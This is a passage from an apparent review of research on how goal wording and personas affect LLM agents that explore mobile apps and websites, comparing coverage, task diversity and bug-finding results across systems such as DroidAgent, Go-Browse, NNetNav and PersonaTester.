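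The modified agent triggered about three times as many of these events as a random tool when each took 100 actions per app. Cherief and colleagues did not run it with DroidAgent's original goal, and they also gave the Observer a running count of the events, so the difference can't be attributed to the new goal alone. The four-module design is slow because every action requires several calls to a model. On apps with four activities or fewer, the random tool triggered about 10% more events within an hour than the agent.

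Other designs combine the profile and the goal. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), a single file contains a persona's role, goals, habits and technical level. The "adversarial attacker" has goals such as bypassing a login, while the "accessibility tester" concentrates on keyboard navigation and colour contrast. Changing the persona also changes the goal, so a tester cannot tell which one caused a difference in behaviour. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* builds personas from testing habits and has the model state an intent before it chooses an action that suits the persona.

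*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, withholds the profile from the agent and gives it to a simulated user, who answers in character. The agent has only a log of what the user did on the phone, when and where, and must infer the user's preferences or ask about them. This suits an assistant, which has to serve the person in the profile rather than act as them.

The most direct challenge to DroidAgent's design comes from Son, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage*. They reran DroidAgent with a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and allowed up to 12 hours or 5,000 actions per app. It reached 65.9% of activities on the same ten small Themis apps that Yoon and colleagues used, for which the 2023 results average 64%. Unless the two studies counted activities differently, the better model and larger budget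 made almost no difference to coverage on these apps. On ten large commercial apps, including Amazon Shopping and Discord, coverage was only 14.9%.

Son and colleagues argue that DroidAgent's Planner is unlikely to think of less obvious functions because it has to come up with a task before the agent has seen the screen where the task would take place. As a result, the agent tends to return to familiar screens. Their own system, ECS, extracts a list of activities from the app's files instead of setting its own tasks. It sends the agent to each activity in turn, with 15 steps to look around. ECS reached 70.4% of activities on the small apps and 39.1% on the large ones. Without the forced visits, its coverage of the large apps fell to 20.4%.

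ECS uses personas only after exploration ends. A model writes reviews of the app as 40 to 50 different users. Each review draws on 16 randomly chosen things that a user could do, or might expect to do, in the app. Another model then checks the reviews against 3,012 features that Son and colleagues collected from real reviews and app descriptions. DroidAgent's tests matched 40.3% of these features. When the prompts included example reviews from another app, the ECS reviews matched 58.0% with varied personas and 54.2% without personas.

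Son and colleagues conclude that a variety of personas helps and that a fixed emotional persona does not. But when the prompts had no example reviews, a persona who was always angry matched 55.5% of the features, compared with 54.2% for the varied personas and 50.1% for no persona. Yoon and colleagues did not run this kind of persona ablation. However, it tests only how a persona affects the reviews, since the agent had finished exploring before any prompt included a persona.

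## How does the wording of the goal change what is explored?

A goal can leave an agent many choices or almost none. For the invented flashcard app, a tester could write any of these:

| Kind of goal | Wording | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| No task | "Explore the app." | Where to go, what to do there and when to stop |
| Breadth | "Visit as many pages as possible." | Which pages to open, and in what order |
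| Named function | "Find out whether two people can share a deck." | Which tasks would settle the question |
| Concrete task | "Share the deck 'Verbs' with leo@example.com." | Which buttons to touch |

There is little direct evidence that telling an agent to explore broadly makes it reach the most screens, or that naming a function takes it deeper into one part of the app. Both effects seem plausible, but researchers who change the goal usually change other parts of the system too, so their results don't isolate the effect of the goal.

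### A breadth goal and a named function

DroidAgent ran all its coverage tests with its default goal of exploring broadly. Yoon and colleagues point out that this goal favours covering functions in a limited time and is not aimed at finding crashes. DroidAgent still found some, including one in the Wikimedia app when someone started uploading a picture and then cancelled. Yoon and colleagues argue that a developer can understand such a crash more easily when it comes with a description of the task, "upload a picture", than when it follows a long series of aimless touches.

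For social apps, Yoon and colleagues suggest a goal that names a function, such as checking whether the app supports interactions between several users. Given this kind of goal, DroidAgent registered two accounts in a simple chat app, and its next task was to start a chat with the second account. An agent told to explore broadly has little reason to register a second account, and a chat app offers fairly little to explore without contacts. According to Yoon and colleagues, apps that need several accounts were out of scope for earlier exploration tools.

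The chat app is a demonstration, not an experiment. Yoon and colleagues did not measure coverage on it or report a run with the default goal, so a run aimed at breadth might also have registered the second account.

*Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) explores websites to collect training data for web agents, and sends two explorers with different goals to each page. The PageExplorer's goal is to collect tasks that a user could perform on that page, including finding information, going to another page and changing content. The NavExplorer's goal is to collect only tasks that involve going to another page. With this narrower goal, the NavExplorer proposed 925 navigation tasks, about a third more than the PageExplorer's 689. The variety of these tasks was almost the same, however. When a language model sorted each set into groups of similar tasks, it found 32 groups in one and 31 in the other.

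The comparison is imperfect because the NavExplorer ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for up to 15 steps per page, while the PageExplorer's total combines shorter runs of the same model with longer runs of GPT-4o. Given the same PageExplorer prompt, Claude proposed 1,439 tasks and GPT-4o only 744, although GPT-4o had twice as many steps. But among tasks that change content, GPT-4o's were more varied, with 243 tasks in 34 groups compared with Claude's 516 in 19. A wording that produces varied tasks with one model may therefore not do so with another.

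Both prompts also included an instruction to prioritize what a typical user would do, and the PageExplorer's included one to avoid niche tasks. These instructions make sense for training an assistant, which will mostly get ordinary requests, but they are probably wrong for finding faults in rarely used parts of a site. Gandhi and Neubig did not test how much difference the instructions made.

### Acting first or choosing the task first

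Web-agent researchers use exploration to collect recordings of agents completing tasks, because human demonstrations are expensive. The obvious method is to have a model look at a page, write some tasks and then attempt them. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in writing the tasks first. A task can be plausible but impossible on the actual site. And a model that has seen only the homepage can't write a task about something it would find only by clicking through several pages, such as a particular person's contributions to a software project.

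NNetNav therefore lets the agent act first and works out the task afterwards:

1. The program picks a persona that suits the site and puts it in the prompt.
2. The prompt tells the agent to simulate a task that this person might perform, without naming one. On full websites the agent must take at least four actions and can take up to 40.
3. After every four actions, a model reads a summary of what has changed and guesses what instruction the agent could have been following. Another prompt scores how well the actions fit that guess.
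4. If the score is too low, the program ends the episode. Otherwise it saves the recording with the guessed instruction as its label, and the agent continues.
5. Afterwards, a model goes through the saved steps and writes a new action for each, so that the actions suit the label.

This exploration is less open than it looks, because the agent is told to simulate a task rather than to see the site, and a check after every four actions ends the episode if the actions so far have no describable purpose. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites that imitate a shop, a forum and other common kinds of site, the check had ended more than 60% of episodes after 16 actions. Stopping early saves a lot of computation, but it may be a drawback for testers, because an agent that opens the settings, backs out and tries a different menu has visited three screens, even if it had no describable purpose.

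On live websites, the prompt also included rules not to sign in or create an account and, on Google Maps, to search for places around the world. The ban on accounts is a sensible precaution on other people's websites, but an agent that follows it never sees anything that requires a login, whatever its persona.

Murty and colleagues ran NNetNav on 20 websites, 15 of them live, and collected 10,272 labelled recordings. To judge the variety, they had GPT-4o sort each site's labels by intent. It found 21 intents per site on average for the self-hosted sites and 25 for the live ones. Some intents were much more common than others, so they also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the entropy H:

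perplexity = e^H.

Perplexity gives the number of equally common intents that would be just as varied. The averages were 13.5 and 16.2. Murty and colleagues included personas to make the recordings more diverse, but they give no perplexity for runs without personas, so these figures do not show whether the personas helped.

A smaller experiment compared exploring first and labelling the tasks afterwards with writing the tasks in advance. Each method used GPT-4o-mini to collect data, and each dataset was then used to train the same small model. The model succeeded on 7.2% of WebArena tasks after training on NNetNav's recordings, and on 4.2% after training on recordings of tasks written in advance. In a third version, an agent carried out NNetNav's labels as instructions from the beginning, and training on those recordings gave 6.0%. Much of the gain seems to come from the tasks the roaming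 agent came across, and some from the recordings themselves.

The prompt used to write tasks in advance also included a persona, again for diversity. Both methods therefore had whatever benefit personas bring, so this experiment does not test the effect of personas either.

### Why separate runs revisit the same pages

Gandhi and Neubig object to NNetNav mainly because its episodes are independent. Each begins at the start of the site with no record of what earlier episodes found, so many visit the same easily found pages.

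A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a website's export page is three links away from the homepage, and that an agent picks the right link with a probability of 0.3 each time. A single run reaches the page with a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance that at least one of k independent runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − 0.027)^k,

which is about 75% for 50 runs. A quarter of the time, all 50 miss it. Meanwhile a page that 90% of runs open gets about 45 visits. Now suppose that one run has found the page just before the export page and that later runs can start there. Each of them has a 30% chance of opening the export page, and ten such runs are enough to reach it with a probability of 97%.

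A persona could help by raising one of the probabilities. An agent acting as someone who worries about losing data may be more likely to look for an export button. But its run still starts at the homepage, and if it finds the page, the next persona doesn't benefit.

Go-Browse builds on earlier discoveries by keeping a map of the site and a list of pages it has found but not yet explored. The program takes a page from the list, and the two explorers propose tasks for it. A strong model tries each task up to three times, and the program keeps the tasks that succeed at least once. If an attempt leads to a new page, that page goes on the list. Cheaper models then attempt the kept tasks, sometimes starting from the task's page and sometimes from the homepage. Starting from the task's page made success more likely, especially for pages deep in the site and for weaker models. Across 100 pages on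 five WebArena sites, the program collected 9,504 recordings of successful attempts at a cost of about $976.

Gandhi and Neubig tested the effect of the restarts by fixing the number of proposed tasks at 30 per site and spreading them over more or fewer starting pages.

| Starting pages per site | Tasks proposed per page | Different web addresses visited on the five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 183 |
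| 5 | 6 | 214 |
| 15 | 2 | 260 |

With 15 starting pages, the agents visited 42% more addresses than with one, without being asked for more variety. The figures don't show how much of the sites the agents covered, since nobody listed all the addresses that the sites contain. One search page can also have many addresses if the search words are part of them. Gandhi and Neubig give only one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

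They then trained the same small model on each dataset separately. It succeeded on 21.7% of WebArena tasks with Go-Browse's data and 18.8% with NNetNav's, a difference that is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.094). The results for individual sites are more informative about exploration. A disproportionate number of the tasks in NNetNav's data were on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and GitLab was the only site where the model did better with NNetNav's data (19.9%) than with Go-Browse's (15.3%). On the shop's administration pages, which are hard to navigate, it succeeded on 14.3% of tasks with NNetNav's data and 25.3% with Go-Browse's.

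Comparing Go-Browse, which has no personas, with NNetNav, which has one in every episode, can't show that personas are unnecessary. The two systems also used different models to collect the data, chose tasks in a different order, and filtered the recordings differently. Neither project tested the effect of removing only the persona.

### What "explore" asks for on its own

The most open wording appears in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), a study of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Lù and Reddy generated 250 personas and sent each to six websites, for a total of 1,500 explorations. Each persona had a name, three professional skills, three interests and a narrative description. The only task in the prompt was to get to know the site's content and functions. The agent had up to 20 steps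 and was to explore for at least ten before reporting that it was done.

Five models attempted all 1,500 explorations, with success rates between 70% and 93%. An exploration counted as successful if the agent took at least ten steps and then produced the exact sentence "I am done exploring the websites." An agent could therefore pass by going back and forth between two pages for ten steps, or fail after seeing the whole site because it announced this in different words. Lù and Reddy say that the measure does not assess the quality of exploration, and they do not report how many pages the agents reached. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, at 93.1%, but when it was later given concrete tasks on the same six sites, it completed fewer than the older Gemini 3 Pro on every site.

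After each exploration, a model wrote two tasks based on the persona and on what the agent had seen. Lù and Reddy give a few examples. Liam O'Connor, a graphic designer who likes street art and film photography, is asked to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on texture and grit. On the map site, he is asked to look for street art galleries and get directions to one. Alice Chen, a data scientist, is asked to create a software repository named "ml-data-pipeline". The personas clearly supplied these topics, but almost anybody using those sites would reply to posts, get directions or create repositories. Another of Alice's tasks, changing the price of the most expensive product in a shop's electronics category, has no obvious connection with data science.

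Five printed examples are too few to characterise 3,000 tasks, but the instructions for writing the tasks encourage variety in topic more than in actions. They call for templates with blanks, such as "find a post containing {{topic}}", so that one template can produce many tasks. Filling the blank differently changes what the agent reads about but leaves the sequence of actions much the same. The instructions also discourage common tasks, such as creating an account, and call for unusual constraints instead, which could lead to new sequences of actions.

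Lù and Reddy trained a small model on the successful recordings of these tasks, and its success rate on WebArena rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. They conclude that the personas contributed, citing a comparison between two sets of 600 training tasks that gave 37.8% and 35.4%. But both sets came from explorations with personas, and the difference was that the lower-scoring set lacked hints that helped a model judge whether a recording was successful. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they have no controlled comparison without personas, because they would have had to redo the exploration and write new tasks.

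### Asking for new things and keeping a list of them

A broad goal alone is not enough to make an agent explore. Voyager, an agent that played the game Minecraft in 2023, had one of the best-known broad goals, to "discover as many diverse things as possible". A language model turned that goal into a curriculum, proposing each task based on what the agent owned and which tasks it had completed or failed. When Voyager's developers replaced the curriculum with tasks in random order, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. Many things in Minecraft require tools that the player has to make first, so a random task is often impossible. The experiment shows the value of choosing feasible tasks, but it did not test different wordings of the goal.

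Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the wording in 2024, in a much simpler setting called a multi-armed bandit. A model repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. To do well, it has to try every button often enough to find the best one before it settles. The researchers changed whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it listed past results one by one or summarised them, and whether the model reasoned before it answered. The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a program-calculated summary of past results. Without the summary, models often settled on a poor button early and never returned to the best one.

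Those models are several generations old, and an app's button labels reveal much of what the buttons do. The result is of historical interest mainly because it distinguishes asking an agent to explore from giving it a usable record of what it has already tried. DroidAgent's planning prompt included both, but the model could disregard the record, and many of the agent's tasks were still repeats.

A program can instead use the record to decide where the agent goes. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) presents an Android agent that tracks which actions it has not yet tried. It reached 64.6% of activities, compared with 60.1% for DroidAgent and 66.7% for human testers. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the tracking may not explain the whole gap of 4.5 percentage points. The gap is also fairly small. With a breadth goal and a list of visited activities in its prompt, DroidAgent reached about 90%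 of the human testers' coverage on these apps.

*VLM-Fuzz* relies less on the goal to decide what to explore. It explores Android apps by depth-first search, following one path through the screens as far as it goes before returning to the last unexplored branch. A model that can read screenshots guides the search, but the algorithm, not the prompt, sets the order of exploration. Another option is to let a conventional testing tool explore by itself until its code coverage stops rising. A language model then reads summaries of the pages so far and directs the tool to functions it has missed. This gives the model a specific target and avoids consulting it before every action.

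Explicit tracking seems to matter more in large apps. When Son and colleagues removed the forced visits to each activity from their system, its coverage of large commercial apps fell by almost half. This is better evidence than a comparison between whole systems because the rest of the agent stayed the same. A large app has many screens several choices away from the start, and an agent that makes each decision independently is likely to miss them.

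But a program can only send an agent to places that its list distinguishes. In the chat app, DroidAgent had already used the registration screen to create its first account. A tracker that counts screens would have marked that screen as visited, and one that counts actions would have marked the "Register" button as tried. Neither record would have given the agent a reason to go back and create a second account. The agent's reason came from its goal, which mentioned several users.

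## Which matters more, the persona or the description of the task?

DroidAgent registered a second account because of its goal, not its persona, but one case can't show whether task descriptions usually influence agents more than personas do. To test that, an experiment has to vary both texts while keeping the available actions the same.

An early study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), separated a game's rules from its context and found that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both. People have also made different choices in the same game depending on whether researchers called it a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the trading study) added personas to the comparison in *The Story Shapes the Agent*.

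### Three games with the same structure

The experiment uses three text-based investigation games. In the first, the agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second, it plays a support engineer with an urgent IT fault, and in the third, a detective investigating a diamond theft from a Victorian mansion.

Each game has four stages in a fixed order. In the disease game, the agent works out the category of disease, then the specific disease, how it spreads, and how to treat it. The other two games follow the same pattern. Between stages, the program clears the agent's context and passes on only its last answer. At every turn, the agent chooses from a menu whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test, or move to another of the six locations. It can use each source only once per stage.

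The ten personas describe learning styles, such as "quick and intuitive" or "methodical and thorough", in about 80 words each, followed by a reminder of one or two sentences. The wording stayed the same in all three games. Three models (LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) each played seven cases of each game three times with every persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variance (η²) in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The persona came out ahead only for LLaMA's share of moves, and only slightly (0.25 against 0.21). GPT-4o's average shares show how large the differences between stories were:

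| Action | Disease | IT fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |
| Moving | 41% | 29% | 24% |

The other two models showed the same pattern, with the most talking in the disease game, the most reading in the IT game and the most testing in the theft game. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 16 measurements of each session. It identified the story at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the persona between 25% and 41% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing.

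Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and attribute them to the models' training text, in which doctors consult people, technicians read documentation and detectives examine evidence. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against any training text.

The agents may instead have adapted sensibly to games in which useful information was in different places. In the IT game, agents that read more succeeded more often with all three models (correlations of 0.32 to 0.35), so reading heavily may have been a good choice. Talking in the disease game correlated negatively with success for GPT-4o (−0.29), as did testing in the theft game for GPT-OSS (−0.25). These two correlations are weak evidence that the story's influence did any harm, because both change sign with at least one other model, and an agent might talk more because a case is already going badly.

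### A story about a grudge

Stories can also change some models' individual decisions. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on positions from the board game Ludo. It presented 40 of the positions twice, once with a neutral history and once with a history in which an opponent had just captured one of the model's pieces. The board was identical both times, so the history had no bearing on the best move. Qwen-Plus chose a different move on 33% of the boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20%, while the other four models did so on at most 6%.

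Jain and Kumar also tested four persona instructions, such as to play aggressively or safely, and most had weak effects. In positions that offered a choice between a capture and a safe square, Claude 3.5 Haiku even captured more often when told to play safely (88% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise). The "greedy" persona had the strongest effects overall. Jain and Kumar suggest this is because it names a concrete aim, advancing towards home, rather than a style.

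### Personas within one story and across stories

Personas mattered a great deal in the investigation games as long as the story stayed the same. In the IT game, the persona's average η² reached 0.64. Within a game, success rates ranged from 0% for some personas to 100% for others. Personas had a weaker effect on how agents explored, including how many of the available sources they used (η² up to 0.29). Someone who tests a single app works within one story, so a persona can still make a large difference.

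A classifier trained and tested on the same story picked the right persona 31.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%, barely better than guessing.

That figure probably overstates the problem. In four of the six combinations of training and test story, the classifier labelled between 71% and 97% of the sessions as the sociable persona. With ten equally common personas, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 10%. One reason may be that agents talk so little in the IT game that a classifier trained there labels every agent in the disease game as sociable. But the same thing happened when the classifier was trained on the disease game and tested on the IT game, which this explanation doesn't account for.

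A gentler test is to ask whether a persona differs from the other personas in the same way in every game. Wang and colleagues first convert each of the 16 measurements to a z-score,

z = (the persona's mean in this game − the mean of all personas in this game) / (the standard deviation across personas in this game).

Suppose the average persona spends 29% of its actions talking in the disease game and 6% in the IT game, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 percentage points. A persona that talks 34% and 8% of the time has a z-score of +1 in both, although it talks four times as much in one game as in the other. The consistency index is then the average correlation between the persona's 16 z-scores in each pair of games:

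index = [r(disease, IT) + r(disease, theft) + r(IT, theft)] / 3.

It is 1 if the persona departs from the average in exactly the same pattern in every game, and near 0 if its pattern in one game doesn't help predict its pattern in another.

Averaged over the models, the sociable persona had the highest index (0.44) and the big-picture persona had the lowest (−0.13). However, the rankings differed greatly between models. The "confident and decisive" persona scored 0.73 with LLaMA and −0.15 with GPT-OSS. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33. Five personas exceeded that threshold with LLaMA, but none did with GPT-4o. A tester therefore can't assume that a persona that behaves consistently with one model will do so with another.

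Keeping only the five most consistent personas raised the classifier's accuracy on a new story to 21.0%, which Wang and colleagues note is double its accuracy with all ten. But if the classifier had only those five to choose from, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Inconsistency across stories isn't necessarily a fault either. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) tested agents with the same personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. Agents with high and low levels of a trait differed most when breaking the ice or making a group decision, and less when negotiating or comforting someone. Han and colleagues point out that human behaviour also varies with the situation.

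A persona looks far more stable when researchers measure what the model says about its character instead of what it does. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in questionnaire answers and 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from the games, because the studies varied different things. But they show that researchers can find a persona highly consistent on a personality test and still know little about how the model will explore an app.

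### Do action words make the difference?

The sociable persona contains the words "conversation" and "discussion", and talking is one of the four actions in the games. The big-picture persona has no such link to an action. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why the sociable persona carries over to other stories and the big-picture one doesn't.

The first piece of evidence is a count of "behavioural anchors". A measurement is an anchor for a persona if its z-score is above 0.3 in all three games, or below −0.3 in all three. The number of anchors accounts for 65% of the variation in the consistency index. But the count and the index come from the same z-scores, and a measurement that is high in every game tends to raise both, so the relationship would be strong even if wording had nothing to do with it.

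Rewriting a persona is a much better test because it changes the text. The original sociable persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The rewritten one "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which is meant to describe the same disposition without naming an action. GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version.

| Pair of games | Original | Rewritten |
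|---|---|---|
| Disease and IT | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| IT and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Consistency index | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The index fell by 95%, but more than four-fifths of the fall came from the IT and theft pair. The original persona hadn't been consistent between the disease game and the other two, and its index of 0.22 was below the 0.33 that random labels sometimes exceed. The change in talking is easier to interpret. Agents with the original persona talked more than average in every game, with z-scores of 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72. After the rewrite, these fell to 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15.

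The rewrite also replaced plain English with jargon, so GPT-4o may have responded less because the text was obscure rather than because it lacked action words. Testing a plain version, such as "likes to work things out with other people", would have distinguished between the two explanations.

A second persona, which examines every available resource once, gave a similar result. Rewriting it without action words reduced its index by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. This time almost all of the drop came from the pairs that include the disease game, where the first persona had little consistency to begin with. But the starting value is puzzling, because the same persona had an index of about zero with GPT-4o in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the size of the drop deserves little confidence, though its direction supports their argument.

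The number of action words in a persona is not enough to predict whether it will carry over. The quick, intuitive persona has no action words but had the second-highest average index, perhaps because skimming and moving on is a distinctive way to play. The persona that examines everything has four but ranked ninth, since its words apply equally to every action. In the flashcard app, "likes to paste very long text into fields" describes a specific action on a form, while "likes to use every feature" hardly distinguishes one button from another.

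### Traits without action words

Evidence from newer models suggests that traits can have a large effect without action words, at least within one task. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The case reports and risk assessments were identical in every run. Only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy changed.

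Bai and colleagues wrote two versions of each persona, one with rules and one with only traits. The rules version of the autocratic chair tells the chair to decide quickly and reject objections briskly. The trait version describes someone whose self-esteem depends on being right, and it does not mention treatment, tests, families or how to run the meeting. The trait version of the avoidant chair describes only an anxious temperament.

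| Chair | Operate now, rules version | Operate now, traits only |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. Relative to that baseline, traits alone kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect and 76% of the avoidant persona's effect. Some traits come close to describing the decision, so a chair who is "drawn to avoiding what you fear" can put off an operation without an action word in the persona.

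More specific behaviour mostly appeared only when the rules named it. The avoidant chair involved the patient's family in the decision in 78% of runs with rules and 7.5% with traits, although the trait description included a wish to share responsibility with as many people as possible. The autocratic chair's plans included a fallback in 40% of runs with rules and in every run with traits. Bai and colleagues note that this fits the account of action words. They also suggest that training may have made models less likely to leave out a fallback or hand the decision to the family unless a prompt explicitly calls for it, because both go against good clinical practice.

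For exploration, the two studies suggest that a trait can change how soon an agent commits or how much it checks, and that an agent is more likely to take an unusual action if its persona names that action. Neither study measured how many screens or functions an agent reached.

### Quotas, coded actions and a fourth story

If action words help, an explicit quota should help even more. Wang and colleagues replaced the personas with instructions to make at least 60% of all actions a single type (reading, talking or testing), and ran 63 sessions with GPT-4o. The target action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of quota and game.

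The story still affected how far the agent complied with the quotas. With quotas, the share of the target action differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points for the same actions without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quotas did not reduce the story's influence, but the gap between games shrank for reading, from about 33 points to at most 27, and grew for testing, from 13 points to at least 17.

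The testing quota had no effect in the theft game. Wang and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since the story already encourages testing. But tests made up less than a fifth of the actions, far below 60%. The agent may instead have run out of tests, because it could use each one only once per stage.

The story's influence doesn't seem to depend on the names of the actions. A further experiment replaced those names with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, which should have removed the effect in the disease game if the word "talk" had triggered it. But the share of talking rose from 31% to 52%, and reading in the IT game stayed at about 59%. Testing in the theft game rose from 18% to 32%, but that change was not statistically significant. With only seven sessions per game, the experiment was too small to compare personas, so it doesn't show whether "conversation" in a persona still has an effect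 when the matching action has a different name.

Wang and colleagues also built a fourth game, in which a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish. They predicted that agents would talk more in this game than the average for the first three, because text about cooking often involves people working together. The result was 21.3%, against an average of 17.7%. The prediction was not very demanding, though, because the IT game lowered the average with only 6%. Agents talked less in the kitchen game than in the disease game. Adding the fourth game left the ranking of personas by consistency almost the same, but half of the pairs of games used to calculate the new consistency index had also been used for the old one.

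### How far the result extends

All four games are investigations with the same four actions, while an app has hundreds of actions, most of them on screens the agent hasn't reached yet. An app also has only one story, because a banking app can't become a flashcard app while its buttons stay the same. The practical lesson therefore mainly concerns people who reuse personas across different products. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current ones.

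The distinction between story and persona is also less clear than the figures suggest. The agent plays a student in one game, an engineer in another and a detective in the third. Wang and colleagues count these roles as part of the story, but many app testers would put "You are a support engineer" in the persona. Some of the influence attributed to the story might therefore come from the role.

A study of real websites gives a more favourable picture of personas. Song and colleagues had agents with 15 personas browse ten sites, including Amazon, YouTube and Reddit. The personas specified habits, such as how far to scroll and whether to rely on search or recommendations. A classifier that saw only the sizes and timing of encrypted data packets identified the persona about 84% of the time. However, the classifier was trained and tested on traffic from the same ten sites, so this result does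 not show that the personas' habits would be recognisable on other sites.

### One request under 15 policies

*WebRider* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the task fixed and varying the persona. Here a persona is a policy for carrying out a request: how widely to search, how much evidence to collect, how much weight to give to cost, when to ask a question and when to stop. Asked for a refurbished camera under $900, a "trust-first" agent checks the seller's reputation and return policy, whereas a "deal hunter" looks at open-box offers as well. Both must meet the same requirements. These personas are mostly instructions rather than dispositions.

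The benchmark pairs each of 768 requests on 42 live websites with five or six of the 15 policies, for 4,096 combinations. Li and colleagues compared the order of action types, such as click, scroll, type and answer, across runs of the same request. At least two policies produced different sequences for 96.5% of the requests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the five or six policies for each request produced between four and five distinct sequences.

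These percentages may overstate the effect of the policies, because one extra scroll is enough to make two sequences different. Li and colleagues report no comparison of repeated runs with the same policy and request. Live websites change and models choose partly at random, so such runs might have differed nearly as often. Some differences do match the policies. When the request was for vegan desserts, the "urgent" agent chose from the list of search results, while the "quality-first" agent opened the page of a particular place before recommending anything.

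The outcome changed much less often than the route. A run passed if it finished, met all the requirements, gathered enough evidence, gave a usable answer and left no serious obstacle unresolved. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.8% of runs passed. For 35.4% of the requests, some policies passed and others failed. Among pairs of policies given the same request, 14.6% had different outcomes. (The Flash figures were 36.3% and 14.9%.)

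If two runs were picked at random from the whole benchmark, the chance that one passed and the other failed would be 2 × 0.388 × 0.612, or about 47%. For two runs of the same request, the figure was only 14.6%, even under different policies. Much of what decided success was therefore common to all runs of a request, such as the task and the website. Pass rates ranged from 0% on some sites, usually because the site blocked the agent, to 90.5% on PyPI, a catalogue of software packages.

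Li and colleagues also tested which information helps the part of the system that chooses individual actions. On 1,024 combinations, the pass rate was 44.6% when this part received only a short command for the next step, 42.6% with the persona added, 45.5% with a structured record of the current intention added, and 46.8% with both added. The difference between adding both and adding neither was not significant (p = 0.166). Repeating the persona for every action may add little because it has already influenced the commands, much as DroidAgent's profile influences the tasks that its Planner writes.

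## Do agents with different personas cover more between them?

In the most careful comparison so far, nine agents with different personas triggered 132 distinct crashes between them, while nine runs of the same agent without a persona triggered 36. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* reports both figures from tests of its system, PersonaTester. However, the tests counted faults, not the screens or functions the agents reached, and the personas described testing habits rather than biographies.

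### Nine personas from human testing records

Each persona combines one of two mindsets (methodical or wandering), one of three strategies (focusing on clickable elements, core functions or input fields) and one of three input habits (short valid text, long valid text or invalid text). Of the 18 possible combinations, nine accounted for 95.4% of the 1,500 records of human testers, and those nine became the personas.

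Each agent worked on 15 apps, 11 of them commercial, with one realistic task per app. It made five 20-minute attempts at each task, with each attempt about twice as long as graduate students needed. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the actions, and GPT-4o interpreted the screenshots. The no-persona agent was the same system with the persona switched off, so this study, unlike the DroidAgent experiments, isolates the effect of the persona text.

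One task was to explore how an app manages alarms. Persona B switched off an alarm, changed it to ring on certain weekdays and saved it. The app would then no longer reopen or delete that alarm. Personas C and E each started a new alarm. Persona C typed invalid characters into the hour and minute fields, while Persona E soon drifted into the settings for vibration and audio channels.

| Persona | Mindset | Concentrates on | Types | Crashes | Functional bugs |
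|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22 | 3 |
| A | Methodical | Clickable elements | Long text | 38 | 3 |
| B | Methodical | Core functions | Short text | 35 | 4 |
| C | Methodical | Input fields | Invalid text | 37 | 3 |
| D | Wandering | Core functions | Invalid text | 30 | 2 |
| E | Wandering | Clickable elements | Short text | 36 | 3 |
| F | Wandering | Input fields | Long text | 29 | 3 |
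| G | Methodical | Clickable elements | Invalid text | 32 | 4 |
| H | Wandering | Core functions | Long text | 33 | 6 |
| I | Methodical | Input fields | Short text | 30 | 3 |

(The study's list of definitions swaps the codes for short and long text, but its worked example and its bug descriptions both fit the assignment in the table.)

### Crashes found alone and together

Every agent with a persona triggered more crashes than the agent without one, with an average of 33.3 against 22. But each agent with a persona also missed between 5 and 12 of the crashes that the agent without one triggered.

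The nine personas had 132 crashes in total, and the nine no-persona repetitions had 36. The two groups had 19 crashes in common, so 113 occurred only with a persona and 17 only without one.

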